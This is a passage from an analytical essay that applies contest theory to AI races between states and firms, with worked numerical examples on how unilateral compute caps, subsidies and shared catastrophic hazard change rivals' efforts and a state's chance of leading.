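A real contest would probably lie between the lottery and the auction. *Discrimination in Contests* (Mealem and Nitzan) describes a family of contests that raise each side's effort to a power before comparing them. A power of 1 gives the lottery, and an infinite power gives the auction. The higher the power, the more a small advantage in compute matters, and the closer the effect of capping the leader is to the abrupt change seen in the auction.

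*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models this dependence for AI, with two countries, a front-runner and a laggard, that each choose between racing and a moratorium. A country that races accepts a safety level of 0.85 instead of 1 and gains the difference of 0.15 as speed. If only the laggard races, the front-runner's odds of winning are divided by $e^{0.15/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is technological uncertainty.

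Suppose the front-runner would win 75% of the time if both paused. If the laggard races alone, the front-runner's chance falls to 69% when $\sigma$ is 0.5, to 52% when it is 0.15 and to 13% when it is 0.05. The same restraint can therefore reduce the front-runner's chance slightly or make its defeat very likely, depending on $\sigma$, which nobody has measured well for AI. Luck and algorithmic insight still matter enough that the extreme auction result seems unlikely to hold exactly, but a government considering a cap can't rule out something fairly close to it.

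### When the trailing state restrains itself

The rival reacts differently when the trailing state is capped instead of the leader. In the lottery example, if the foreign state, which is behind, caps its effort at $y = 4$, the home state's best response is $\sqrt{100y} - y = 20 - 4 = 16$, so the leader reduces its effort from 18.75 to 16.

The foreign state's chance of winning drops from 25% to 20%, but its expected payoff rises from 6.25 to 8, because it saves more on effort than it loses in expected winnings. The home state's payoff also rises, from about 56 to 64. A state that is behind can therefore gain by capping itself, even if it cares only about winning and saving effort. But the cap has to hold, because once the home state has cut its effort to 16, the foreign state would prefer to raise its own from 4 to about 7.

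In the auction, a cap on the trailing state also leads the leader to reduce its effort. If the foreign state caps itself at 5 and the home state has no cap, the home state's average effort falls from 4 to 3.4. The foreign state's chance of winning falls from 40% to 16%, but its expected gain is zero either way. A cap just below 8 on the foreign state makes almost no difference, because the home state could already outbid it. The same cap on the home state removes that advantage and reverses the odds.

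Raising the trailing state's unit cost of effort also leads both states to exert less effort. If an export ban raised the foreign state's unit cost from 3 to 4, efforts in the lottery would again be 16 and 4. But the foreign state's expected payoff would drop to 4, whereas its own voluntary cap would raise it to 8.

The home state could combine such a ban with its own cap, as Sanders's data centre bill would. If the home state caps itself at 12, the foreign unit cost has to rise from 3 to about 3.6 to keep foreign effort at 6.25, and to about 4.7 to restore the home state's 75% chance. In this illustrative example, stopping the rival from speeding up takes a much smaller cost increase than protecting the home state's original lead.

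### Dixit's rule

These reactions follow from a general result in contest theory. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, analysed a contestant that can commit to a level of effort before its rival chooses. When the two contestants are unequal, the favourite commits to more effort than it would choose in a simultaneous contest, and the underdog commits to less. Baik and Shogren (2008), in a comment of the same title, define the favourite as the contestant whose chance of winning the simultaneous contest exceeds one half.

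An extra unit of effort is worth most when a contest is close. A cap that moderately reduces the leading state's effort makes the contest closer, so the trailing state tries harder. A cap that reduces the trailing state's effort makes the contest more lopsided, so the leader can reduce its effort too. If a cap cuts the leader's effort so far that it falls behind, further cuts have this second effect, and the other state can ease off.

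In the lottery example, the home state would gain most by committing to more effort instead of capping it. If it could credibly promise an effort of 33.3, even the foreign state's first unit of effort would not be worthwhile, so the foreign state would give up. The home state would then win for certain and gain 66.7, compared with 56.25 in the original contest. A cap that prevents such a promise deprives the home state of this extra gain, even if the cap is too high to limit its effort in normal times.

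The rule also suggests who should move first. *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models* (Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi, 2010) describes two earlier studies in which contestants choose the order of their moves. In both, the underdog always goes first, with a low effort, and the favourite waits and responds. No other order would make one contestant better off without making the other worse off. On this reasoning, the trailing state has the most to gain from announcing a cap first, but most proposals for unilateral caps are aimed at the United States, which is ahead.

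Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, showed that the rule holds for a large family of contests in which luck affects performance, not just those that use the exact lottery formula. In all of them, a contestant's best response, like the foreign state's in the table, rises as the rival's effort grows, peaks when the two are even, and then falls.

This rule requires that effort and luck combine in the same way for both sides, so that either could match the other's prospects by making the same effort. If the states' research methods differ, for example because one bets on unusual ideas whose results vary more, the favourite may not reduce its effort when the underdog does. The rule could therefore be less reliable if one state mainly scales up known methods and the other looks for ways around a shortage of chips.

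People seem to follow the rule only roughly. *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) reports an experiment in which favourites who moved first committed more effort than predicted for a contest with simultaneous moves, and underdogs often chose the best response. Together, the contestants also used up significantly more of the prize's value than predicted for such a contest. The experiment supports the claim that leaders press their advantage, but it did not test what happens when a leader has to hold back.

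The case for expecting rivals to speed up is stronger in one respect when there are more than two contestants. Dixit found that if none of a contestant's rivals has a better than even chance of winning, the contestant would gain by committing to extra effort, because its rivals would reduce theirs. By the same logic, they would increase their effort if it reduced its own.

### What the models assume

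These results all assume a fixed prize, no copying, no shared hazard and a single round. Relaxing any of these assumptions can change how the rival responds, and some changes favour a cap.

Racing may shrink the prize, for example by leading both states to deploy unreliable systems that do economic damage. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi study contests in which each side's effort reduces the prize. Being the favourite or the underdog then no longer determines who should move first, and a contestant that chooses to move first commits to less effort than it would in a simultaneous contest. Even equally matched contestants typically have a reason to commit. In such a contest, a leading state might gain by restraining itself, which is the opposite of Dixit's result. How strongly this applies to AI depends on how much of the prize racing destroys rather than shifts to someone else.

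The models also assume that the foreign state learns nothing from the home state's work. If the foreign state can copy that work, a cap on the home state slows both states, and the home state loses less of its lead than these examples suggest.

A shared hazard gives the foreign state a reason to slow down that has nothing to do with winning. In Gan's model of equally matched firms, rivals' reactions to one firm's slight restraint depend on the ratio of the prize to what a firm is worth even if it loses. With $N$ firms, the rivals slow down if this ratio is above $N(N-2)$ and speed up if it is below. For three firms the threshold is 3, which is the ratio Gan assumes, so slight restraint by one firm leaves the others' choices unchanged. For two contestants the threshold is zero, so a rival would slow down however small the prize was, because its better odds of winning give it more to lose in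 a catastrophe. This applies only when the two are nearly level. If one is well ahead, its restraint also makes the contest closer, which pushes the rival to speed up.

In a single round, each state must choose without first seeing whether the other stops. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rivals, which they note could be states such as the United States and China. Each rival keeps advancing the frontier until it decides to stop for good, and advancing risks a disaster that would end both rivals' payoffs. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each keeps going whatever the other does, and a unilateral stop achieves little. When the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops too.

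If each rival can see immediately when the other stops, neither races past the point where a rival racing alone would stop. A rival that stops there knows the other will notice and will have no reason to continue. But if news of a stop travels slowly, both may keep racing until disaster, because neither can count on the other to respond in time. The same can happen if each doubts that the other is rational enough to stop. If trust is low enough, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium.

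## How do the results change when the contest among firms sits inside the contest between states?

A national cap can make a state lose its lead while making its firms more profitable. Firms, not governments, usually decide how much compute goes into research, and each spends partly to beat its domestic competitors. Models that treat each state as a single contestant leave out this domestic competition.

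### Four firms in two countries

Suppose the home state has three AI firms and the foreign state has one. World leadership is worth 100 to the firm that gets it, and a unit of effort costs 1. A home firm wins if its state leads the foreign state and the firm leads the other home firms.

If both contests are lotteries, the home state leads with probability $X/(X+y)$, where $X$ is the home firms' total effort and $y$ is the foreign firm's effort. A home firm that spends $x_i$ leads at home with probability $x_i/X$. Its chance of winning is the product of the two:

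$$\frac{X}{X+y}\cdot\frac{x_i}{X}=\frac{x_i}{X+y}.$$

The home firms' total effort cancels out, so each firm's chance of winning is its share of the world's effort, and the two-level contest becomes a single contest among four firms. Each firm adds effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by 1. If total effort is $S$ and firm $i$'s effort is $x_i$, this condition is $100(S-x_i)/S^2=1$, and four identical firms meet it when each puts in 18.75 units. The home state leads 75% of the time because it has three of the four firms.

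If the three home firms merged, the merged firm and the foreign firm would each spend 25, and each state would have a 50% chance of leading. Competition among the home firms therefore adds 25 percentage points to the home state's chance of leading, but it more than doubles their total spending.

Now the home state caps each of its firms at 10. All three spend up to the cap, for a total of 30. The foreign firm's best response is $\sqrt{100 \times 30}-30$, or 24.8, and the home state's chance of leading falls to 30/54.8, or 55%.

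| Cap on each home firm | Home effort | Foreign effort | World effort | Home state's chance of leading | Profit of each home firm | Foreign firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 18.8 | 75 | 75% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 15 | 45 | 22.1 | 67.1 | 67% | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 30 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 55% | 8.3 | 20.5 |
| 8.3 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 8.3 | 25 |
| 5 | 15 | 23.7 | 38.7 | 39% | 7.9 | 37.5 |
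| 2.1 | 6.3 | 18.8 | 25 | 25% | 6.3 | 56.3 |

Under the cap of 10, the home firms cut their effort by 26.25 units and the foreign firm adds 6.0. Leakage, the share of the home cut offset by more effort elsewhere, is therefore about 23%. This is close to the leakage of a quarter in the lottery between two single states, because the foreign firm's best response depends only on total home effort, not on how many firms supply it.

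In the lottery between single states, tightening the leader's cap always reduced the effort of whichever state spent more. But here no firm starts out bigger than the others, so the foreign firm becomes the top spender as soon as the cap binds. Its effort rises by a third under the cap of 10 and stays above 18.75 until the cap drops below 2.1. If the speed of frontier AI depends on the largest single research effort rather than on the world total, most caps in this example would speed up the frontier and move it abroad.

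### Why capped firms can earn more

Without a cap, one more unit of effort costs a home firm 1 and raises its expected winnings by 1. Those winnings come equally from the other three firms, two of which are home firms, so only a third comes from abroad. For the three home firms together, the extra unit costs 1 and brings in 0.33. They would all do better if they all spent less, but none of them gains by cutting back alone, and a cap makes them cut back together.

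Under the cap of 10, each home firm's chance of winning falls from 25% to 18%, which reduces its expected winnings by 6.7. But it also saves 8.75 on compute, so its profit rises from 6.25 to 8.3. Profit is highest at a cap of 8.3, where the home state's lead has disappeared. Profit stays above its original level at any cap down to 2.1, where the foreign state leads three times out of four.

A government should therefore be careful about treating its firms' support for a cap as a sign that the cap will not hurt the country's position. The firms could support it because it saves them money, for safety reasons, or both. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. In a UChicago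 Harris summary of this work (2026), Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may back industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

The home firms gain from the cap only if luck plays a large part in who wins. In an auction, where the highest effort always wins at both levels, four identical firms compete away the whole prize and each expects zero profit. If the home firms are capped at 10, the foreign firm can always outbid them. By the same reasoning as in the auction between two states, its expected profit is 90, the home firms' stays at zero, and the home state leads about 0.5% of the time. The cap therefore removes almost all of the home state's chance of leading without raising its firms' profits.

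### Separate fights at home and abroad

In the four-firm example, each firm uses the same compute to compete with domestic and foreign firms. Economists have mostly studied two-level contests in which members of a group spend separately on each level. For example, a province might lobby the national government for money, and its districts might then lobby the province for their shares.

Katz and Tokatlidu (1996), in *Group competition for rents*, modelled a two-stage contest in which groups compete first and the members of the winning group then fight over the prize. They found that the total spent depends on how people are distributed across groups as well as on how many people there are, and that groups of unequal size waste less. Wärneryd (1997), in *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization*, compared a federal system with a single central government and found that people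 spend less in total under the federal one, even though it adds a second layer of conflict.

Six identical firms competing for a prize of 100 can illustrate both results. In a single contest, they would spend 83 in total. If they were split evenly between two countries, and the countries competed first, their expected total spending would be 72. With four firms in one country and two in the other, it would be 60. Firms spend less in the first stage because the winning country's firms must then spend heavily to compete with each other. In a country with three firms, each would expect to win 33 in this domestic contest and spend 22 on it, so winning the first stage is worth only 11 to each firm.

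This saving depends on the fights happening one after the other. Münster (2004), in *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, studied the case where group members choose their effort in both fights at once. In that case, if luck matters equally in the two fights, the number of groups does not affect total spending, and the six firms would again spend 83. Münster concluded that Wärneryd's result came mainly from the sequence of the fights.

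Order also has a large effect on which country leads. Dasgupta and Gupta (2024), in *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests*, compared the possible sequences, including for a group that faces a single outsider. Their formulas can be applied to three home firms and one foreign firm:

- If the firms fight the foreign rival first and each other afterwards, the home state leads only 10% of the time. The home firms together spend 1 on the first fight, and the foreign firm spends 9.
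- If the home firms first compete to choose a champion, and the champion alone takes on the foreign firm, the home state leads 50% of the time.
- If both fights happen at once, the formula gives 25%. With three home firms this is not quite an equilibrium, though, because a firm could raise its expected profit slightly by spending more on both fights.

All three figures are well below the 75% in the four-firm example. When efforts are separate, each home firm prefers to leave the foreign contest to the others, so having more firms no longer helps the country.

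A cap can help the home state when the foreign fight comes first. Suppose each home firm may spend at most 10 in each fight. If the home state won the foreign fight, each firm would spend 10 on the domestic fight instead of 22 and keep 23 instead of 11. Because winning the foreign fight is now worth more to them, the home firms spend 3.6 on it instead of 1, and the home state's chance of leading rises from 10% to 19%.

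AI development is probably closer to the four-firm example, because a better model helps a firm against every competitor at once. But firms also spend on sales, hiring each other's staff and lobbying for government contracts, which mainly affects their position at home. A compute cap would not limit this spending directly, so the result that a cap helps the home state would apply only to the extent that firms use compute to compete with their domestic rivals.

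Münster also modeled groups in which each member divides a fixed amount of time between production, fighting inside the group and fighting outsiders. In one version of the model, with two groups of three members each, if the outside contest becomes twice as decisive, meaning that effort counts for more and luck for less, the share of time members spend on internal fights falls from 73% to 67% and the share they spend fighting outsiders rises from 9% to 17%. Münster calls this the group cohesion effect. The reverse also holds, so a group whose members fight less among themselves fights outsiders harder.

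Neither effect appears when the prize is fixed and members can buy as much effort as they like. But a binding compute cap gives each firm a fixed amount of compute, so capped firms might respond to a stronger foreign rival by moving compute from domestic rivalry to frontier research. The cap would then harm the home state less than the four-firm example suggests.

### Changing the four-firm example

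Each row of the table shows the effect of the cap when one feature of the original example changes. In the champion row, the cap of 10 applies separately to the contest at home and the contest abroad.

| | Home state's chance of leading, without and with the cap | Foreign effort, without and with the cap | Profit of each home firm, without and with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 75%, 55% | 18.8, 24.8 | 6.3, 8.3 |
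| Only a home champion competes abroad | 50%, 32% | 25, 21.6 | 2.8, 2.4 |
| Home firms learn from each other (cap of 3.2) | 60%, 44% | 24, 24.6 | 14, 11.4 |
| Three foreign firms | 50%, 38% | 41.7, 49.3 | 2.8, 2.6 |
| Foreign firm's effort costs half as much | 43%, 39% | 49, 47.5 | 2.0, 2.9 |
| Highest effort always wins | 75%, 0.5% | 25, 9.5 | 0, 0 |

**Only the best firm counts.** The original example adds up the compute of all three home firms. This is reasonable if each unit of compute is like a separate attempt at a breakthrough, since more attempts give a country a better chance of making the best one. It is less reasonable if a country's position depends on its largest single project, because firms that keep their results secret cannot combine their compute. If only the best home firm competes abroad, the home state starts level with the foreign state. The cap then puts the home state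 behind, and the foreign firm reduces its effort instead of raising it. The home firms lose a little from the cap because the one competing abroad expects to earn less there.

**Home firms learn from each other.** Suppose a home firm gets half as much from a unit of another home firm's research as from a unit of its own. Each home firm then spends only 6, because its research also helps its competitors. The table uses a cap of 3.2, the same percentage cut as in the original example. This cap lowers the home firms' profits as well as the home state's chance of leading, because each firm benefits less from the others' research.

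A little learning between firms is enough to cause this reversal. A slight cap reduces home profits whenever a home firm gets more than about 19% as much from another's research as from its own. Leahy and Neary (1999), in *R&D spillovers and the case for industrial policy in an open economy*, cite estimates of 20% to 50% for spillovers between domestic firms in different industries. Frontier AI firms compete directly and try to keep secrets from each other, but they also hire each other's staff and study each other's products, so 19% does not seem high. The same estimates put international spillovers within an industry at 50% to 95%. A foreign AI firm would therefore probably learn a lot from the home firms, and capping them would slow the foreign firm too.

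Gan considers the extreme case in which every firm publishes its capability findings at once. In his model, the firms then slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none of them can get ahead. He notes that real releases fall short of this and that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

**The foreign state pools its firms.** If the foreign state also has three firms and there is no cap, each country has a 50% chance of leading. Merging the foreign firms into one national project would, by itself, leave the foreign side worse off. The merged firm would spend 18.75, compared with 41.7 for the three separate firms combined, and the home state's chance of leading would rise to 75%. The foreign side's total profit would also fall from 8.3 to 6.3, because the home firms would respond by spending more.

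Pooling makes more sense if it stops the foreign firms from duplicating each other's work. The merger would have to cut the cost of each unit of effective effort by 40% to restore even odds. If it halved the cost, the home state's chance of winning would fall to 43%, and home firms would spend only 12.2 each even without a cap. A cap of 10 would then lower the home state's chance by only four percentage points. It would also slightly reduce foreign effort, because the foreign firm would already be ahead and could ease off.

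### When governments subsidise research

Governments can also change the contest by paying for research. Spencer and Brander (1983) modelled governments that set policy before their firms compete in research, and Leahy and Neary extended the model to include spillovers. In each industry, one home firm and one foreign firm sell the same product in a third country. The home government first sets its subsidies for research and exports, then the firms choose how much research to do and, after that, how much to produce. The government wants to maximise the home firms' profits minus the cost of the subsidies.

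Research lowers a firm's production costs, so the firm will sell more, and its rival, knowing this, will produce less. This gives each firm a reason to do more research than would minimise its own costs. But a government that can subsidise exports has a more direct way to make the foreign rival produce less. Spencer and Brander's model implies that such a government should tax research to stop the home firm overspending on it.

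Leahy and Neary found that spillovers to other home firms are a reason to subsidise research, but don't always justify a subsidy. If demand is linear and the home industries are identical, their formula implies a tax when a firm's research lowers the other home firm's costs by less than a third as much as its own, and a subsidy when it lowers them by more. Under these models, a government therefore has some economic reason to restrain its firms' research, apart from safety, but only if it has another way to support them against foreign competitors, which a compute cap alone does not provide.

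In *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy without Government Commitment*, Leahy and Neary show that the home country's research subsidy and welfare are both higher when its government can credibly commit to its policy.

The four-firm example has no exports to subsidise, so a foreign government could only support research. If it wants to maximise its firm's profit minus the cost of the subsidy, its best choice without a home cap is to pay 40% of the firm's costs. The foreign firm then raises its effort from 18.75 to 41.7, each home firm cuts its effort from 18.75 to 13.9, and the home state's chance of leading drops from 75% to 50%. The foreign firm's profit minus the cost of the subsidy rises from 6.25 to 8.3.

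The foreign subsidy is profitable only because it makes the home firms spend less. If the home state has already capped them at 10, a moderate subsidy does not have this effect, because they would still like to spend more than the cap allows. The foreign firm's extra spending then exceeds its extra winnings. A foreign government that cared only about net profit would therefore offer no subsidy, and the home state would lead 55% of the time, compared with 50% without a cap, when the foreign government does subsidise.

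This result depends heavily on the foreign government's motives. A government that wants AI leadership for military or political reasons might subsidise research even at a financial loss. If it paid half of its firm's costs, the home state's chance under the cap would fall to 39%. This seems the more realistic case, since governments often describe AI leadership as a matter of national security.

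### Models of AI races

Most formal models of AI races have only one level of competition. In a model where the contestants are firms, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms put more of their resources into speed when the industry is divided among more of them. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris's summary, this is because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

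Their results give reason for caution about compute caps, even though their model has no rival states. In the model, giving each firm fewer resources always delays AGI, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. In markets with few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. A cap could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous, unless it exempted compute for safety research, as the AI Futures Project's floors would.

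*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models competing firms and describes conditions under which they invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. It concludes that verifying AI research would slow the race during development but make the final stage less stable. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, but he studies verified restraint between countries in a separate paper. He also cites Jensen and colleagues (2023), whose work on compute prices and safety subsidies likewise has a single level of competitors.

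Other models, such as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, treat states as the contestants. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's work on international technology races also treats each state as a single competitor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two rivals can be firms or states, but not both at once.

None of these models puts competing firms inside competing states, and no published model seems to cover a one-country compute cap in a two-level contest. The four-firm example combines known results from contest theory, but nobody has fitted its numbers to data on AI. It also has no shared hazard, so it cannot show whether slower home firms and a faster foreign one would make a catastrophe more or less likely overall.

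Another kind of model has a second level made up of regulators instead of rival states. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, AI developers and regulators who copy whatever works best for others in their position. In the basic version, a regulator always does better by not enforcing the rules, because enforcement costs it money and brings no reward. Paying regulators for catching unsafe developers can change this, as can letting users see which regulators enforce the rules.

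The four-firm example assumes perfect enforcement at home, but a home regulator could have a similar reason to be lenient. Each home firm would gain by exceeding the cap while the others kept to it. At a cap of 10, one more unit of effort would cost a home firm 1 and bring in about 1.5, with about 0.8 coming from the foreign firm and 0.7 from the other two home firms. A regulator that wanted its country to lead might therefore be tempted to let firms exceed the cap.

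## When does a state gain by capping its own firms alone?

A state gains from capping its own firms alone if the added safety and the money its firms save are together worth more to it than the leadership it gives up. In several recent models, restraint can be in a state's own interest, but in most of them this requires that the rival also hold back or that the capped state keep a good chance of winning.

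### Adding the state's aims to the four-firm example

So far the government in the four-firm lottery has had no aims of its own. Suppose it values its country's leadership at $S$, on the same scale that gives leadership a value of 100 to the winning firm. It also counts its firms' profits, and it loses $h$ for each unit of effort anywhere in the world, because effort adds to a shared hazard.

If the home firms' total effort is $X$, the foreign firm's best response brings world effort to $10\sqrt{X}$. The home state's chance of leading is its share of that, $\sqrt{X}/10$, and its payoff is

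$$S\,\frac{\sqrt{X}}{10} + \left(10\sqrt{X} - X\right) - 10h\sqrt{X}.$$

The first term is the value of leading times the chance of leading. The bracket is the home firms' profit, their expected winnings minus what they spend. The last term is the expected harm from the hazard.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause the home state a loss of 1,000, and each unit of world effort raises its probability by 0.08 percentage points. Then $h$, the home state's expected loss per unit of world effort, is 0.8, and the 75 units of effort in the uncapped contest create a 6% risk of catastrophe.

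Without a cap, home effort is 56.25. If a cap removes one unit of it, three things change:

- The home state's chance of leading falls by 1/150, which costs it $S/150$.
- The home firms' combined profit rises by 1/3, because they were spending partly to beat each other.
- The foreign firm adds a third of a unit, so world effort falls by only two thirds of a unit, which saves the state $2h/3$.

A binding cap therefore pays when $S/150 < 1/3 + 2h/3$, or

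$$S < 50 + 100h.$$

The 50 comes from the money a cap saves the firms. Even with no hazard, a government that valued leadership at less than 50 would cap its firms just to stop them from wasting money competing with each other. When a cap benefits the state, the best cap limits total home effort to $(5 + S/20 - 5h)^2$.

When $S = 100$ and $h$ is 0.2, the threshold is 70 and the state should not cap. If $h$ is 0.8 instead, the threshold is 130, and the best cap limits home effort to 36, or 12 per firm. The home state then leads 60% of the time.

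| | No cap | Cap of 12 per firm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World effort | 75 | 60 | −15 |
| Value of leading | 75 | 60 | −15 |
| Home firms' profits | 18.75 | 24 | +5.25 |
| Harm from the hazard if $h$ = 0.2 | −15 | −12 | +3 |
| Harm from the hazard if $h$ = 0.8 | −60 | −48 | +12 |
| State's payoff if $h$ = 0.2 | 78.75 | 72 | −6.75 |
| State's payoff if $h$ = 0.8 | 33.75 | 36 | +2.25 |

The gain at the higher hazard is small and depends on the firms' savings, because the extra safety is worth 12 and the state loses 15 in leadership. A government that ignored its firms' profits would gain from a cap only if $S < 100h$, and at $h = 0.8$ it would not impose one.

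A cap has more extreme effects if the firm with the highest effort always wins. A cap of 10 per firm then cuts the home state's chance of leading from 75% to 0.5%, but it also cuts expected world effort from 100 to about 10, because the foreign firm can win with little effort. The firms' profits stay at zero. The state gains from this cap if $S$ is less than about $121h$, so at $h = 0.8$ a state with $S = 100$ would narrowly reject it. The large safety gain also depends on the foreign firm easing off once it has won, which it might not do if going further were profitable in itself.

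### Whose effort creates the hazard?

The threshold treats a unit of effort as equally dangerous everywhere. If home effort costs the state $h_H$ per unit and foreign effort $h_F$, the condition becomes

$$S < 50 + 150h_H - 50h_F.$$

With $h_H = 0.8$, the threshold is 170 if foreign effort is harmless and 130 if it is as dangerous as home effort. A state with $S = 100$ stops gaining from the cap once foreign effort is 1.75 times as dangerous as home effort. If it is three times as dangerous, the danger from the extra foreign effort cancels the whole safety gain from a slight cap.

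Some dangers fall mostly on the state that races. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a national project to build superintelligence could provoke a rival to attack the data centres, and that even if the project succeeded, it would give a few people enough power at home to threaten democracy. A state that caps its own firms reduces both dangers whatever its rival does, so they belong in $h_H$ and strengthen the case for a lone cap.

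The hazard may also depend on the most advanced technology rather than on everyone's total effort. Fudenberg and Koh assume this in *Racing to Ruin*, so in their model a rival just behind the leader adds nothing to the hazard. If the hazard in the four-firm example depended on the largest single effort, the cap of 12 would increase it, because the foreign firm's effort would rise from 18.75 to 24. But no firm in that example has a head start. If the home firms are well ahead, the hazard depends on their technology, and a cap reduces it for as long as they stay ahead.

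Gan (2026) quantifies that case in *Agreements Have a Clock* by adding a foreign follower, six months behind the leader, to his model of the takeoff period. The follower builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months but continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% if both paused.

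This is the strongest numerical case for restraint without a partner, but Gan's baseline generously assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by intervening to stop the other's programme. After a joint pause of 24 months, the risk is 7% under this assumption but 79% if the follower stays dangerous until it finishes too.

The design of a lone rule matters as well. Gan examines versions of two rules, a monthly risk ceiling and a requirement that only older models help with research. When the leader has no rival, they reduce risk from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. When a follower is racing, they raise global risk from 80% to 97% and 87%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives the less careful follower time to catch up. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period. With 5% of compute for capability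 research and 25% for safety, global risk falls to 41%.

If Gan's model is roughly right, the risk ceiling that the AI Futures Project prefers in the long run could backfire unless the follower has slowed down too. The percentages are illustrative because they are based on the same assumed risks as his model of domestic firms.

### Slowing down while ahead

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) derive a cutoff for how dangerous the frontier must be before a leader gains by slowing down against a rival that never will. Their two players are firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each player can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction $g$ of full speed, and both players are in danger whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of that knowledge.

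Consider a leader exactly at the limit of what is safe. It can race, or it can pace itself to advance only as fast as safety does. If full-speed progress raises its profits at a rate $\alpha$, racing adds $(1-g)\alpha$ to their growth but exposes the leader to the hazard. The rival's progress also hurts the leader's profits, at a rate $\beta$, but the rival moves at full speed either way, so this loss drops out of the comparison. Slowing down alone pays when

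$$\lambda > (1-g)\alpha,$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant hazard rate that would do as much harm as the rising hazard of a race.

Suppose full-speed progress raises profits by 20% a year and safety advances half as fast as capabilities can. A leader then gains from holding back alone for a while if the hazard is above 10% a year. If the rival's progress lowers the leader's profits by 10% a year and the hazard is between 5% and 10%, the two sides may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Below 5%, neither side will keep pacing.

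A leader that holds back alone loses little when the hazard is just below the cutoff at which lone restraint becomes worthwhile. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is nine tenths of that cutoff, and a leader that paces itself until the rival catches up, and then races, earns about 1.5% less than if it raced throughout.

In this model, a state can gain by capping its own firms alone only while it is ahead. Once the rival catches up, the rival's speed determines the danger, and the former leader can no longer reduce it by holding back.

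*Racing to Ruin* begins with two equal rivals and finds that stopping is always worth less than racing if the other never follows. The one that stops gives up its growth, but the danger continues because its rival keeps advancing. One example assumes an extreme hazard, high enough to expect a disaster within about a year if its rates are annual. Stopping alone is then worth 0.74 years of current profit, racing forever is worth 1.18 years, and an immediate stop by both is worth 10 years. If the rival would see a stop at once, a 5% chance that it would follow is enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

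These results also assume that stopping removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that if existing models remain dangerous, growth in the risk, rather than its level, gives a player reason to stop. A severe but steady hazard would not slow the race, and a higher steady hazard could prolong it, because players who may soon lose everything have less to protect. The $h$ in the four-firm example should therefore include only the danger that further effort adds.

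### How bad is a foreign win?

Most of the disagreement about lone caps is probably about $S$. Suppose a government thinks a foreign lead would be as bad as the catastrophe, which the earlier illustration counted as a loss of 1,000. Then $S$ is 1,000, and the state gains from a cap only if $h$ is above 9.5. When $h$ is 9.5, the uncapped race carries a 71% risk of catastrophe. A government with this view would therefore reject a lone cap at almost any level of risk it might plausibly believe.

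The idea that hostility drives risk goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents an early formal model of AI races. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is "enmity". At $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

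If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity $e$, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the rival could win by taking fewer precautions. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, it can choose 0.6. To overtake it, the rival would have to go below 0.3, which would give the rival less than a 30% chance of success. The rival values the leader's success half as much as its own, so it gains nothing by replacing the leader's 60% chance with that smaller chance of its own.

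A leader in this model therefore uses its lead to be safer but never gives up the lead. More information can increase the risk of disaster, because a leader that knows its rival is close takes more risk. With two fully hostile teams and capability levels spread evenly between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and 67% if everyone knows everyone's. The model doesn't allow $e$ above 1, so it leaves out teams that think a rival's success would be worse than disaster.

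Katzke and Futerman argue that such a race is a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back.

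The payoffs rest on the argument that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who want to race assume, it would also be disastrous to lose control of and worth a war to prevent. This is a good reason to think mutual restraint is better than a mutual race, but a weaker reason to think a state would turn down a lone victory. The payoff of 2 for the lone racer assumes that it would. If that payoff were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Even with the original numbers, a state that is sure its rival will race gets 1 by racing and 0 by capping itself.

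Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state races despite the danger. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that if it does not, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, so it takes the 10% risk and builds.

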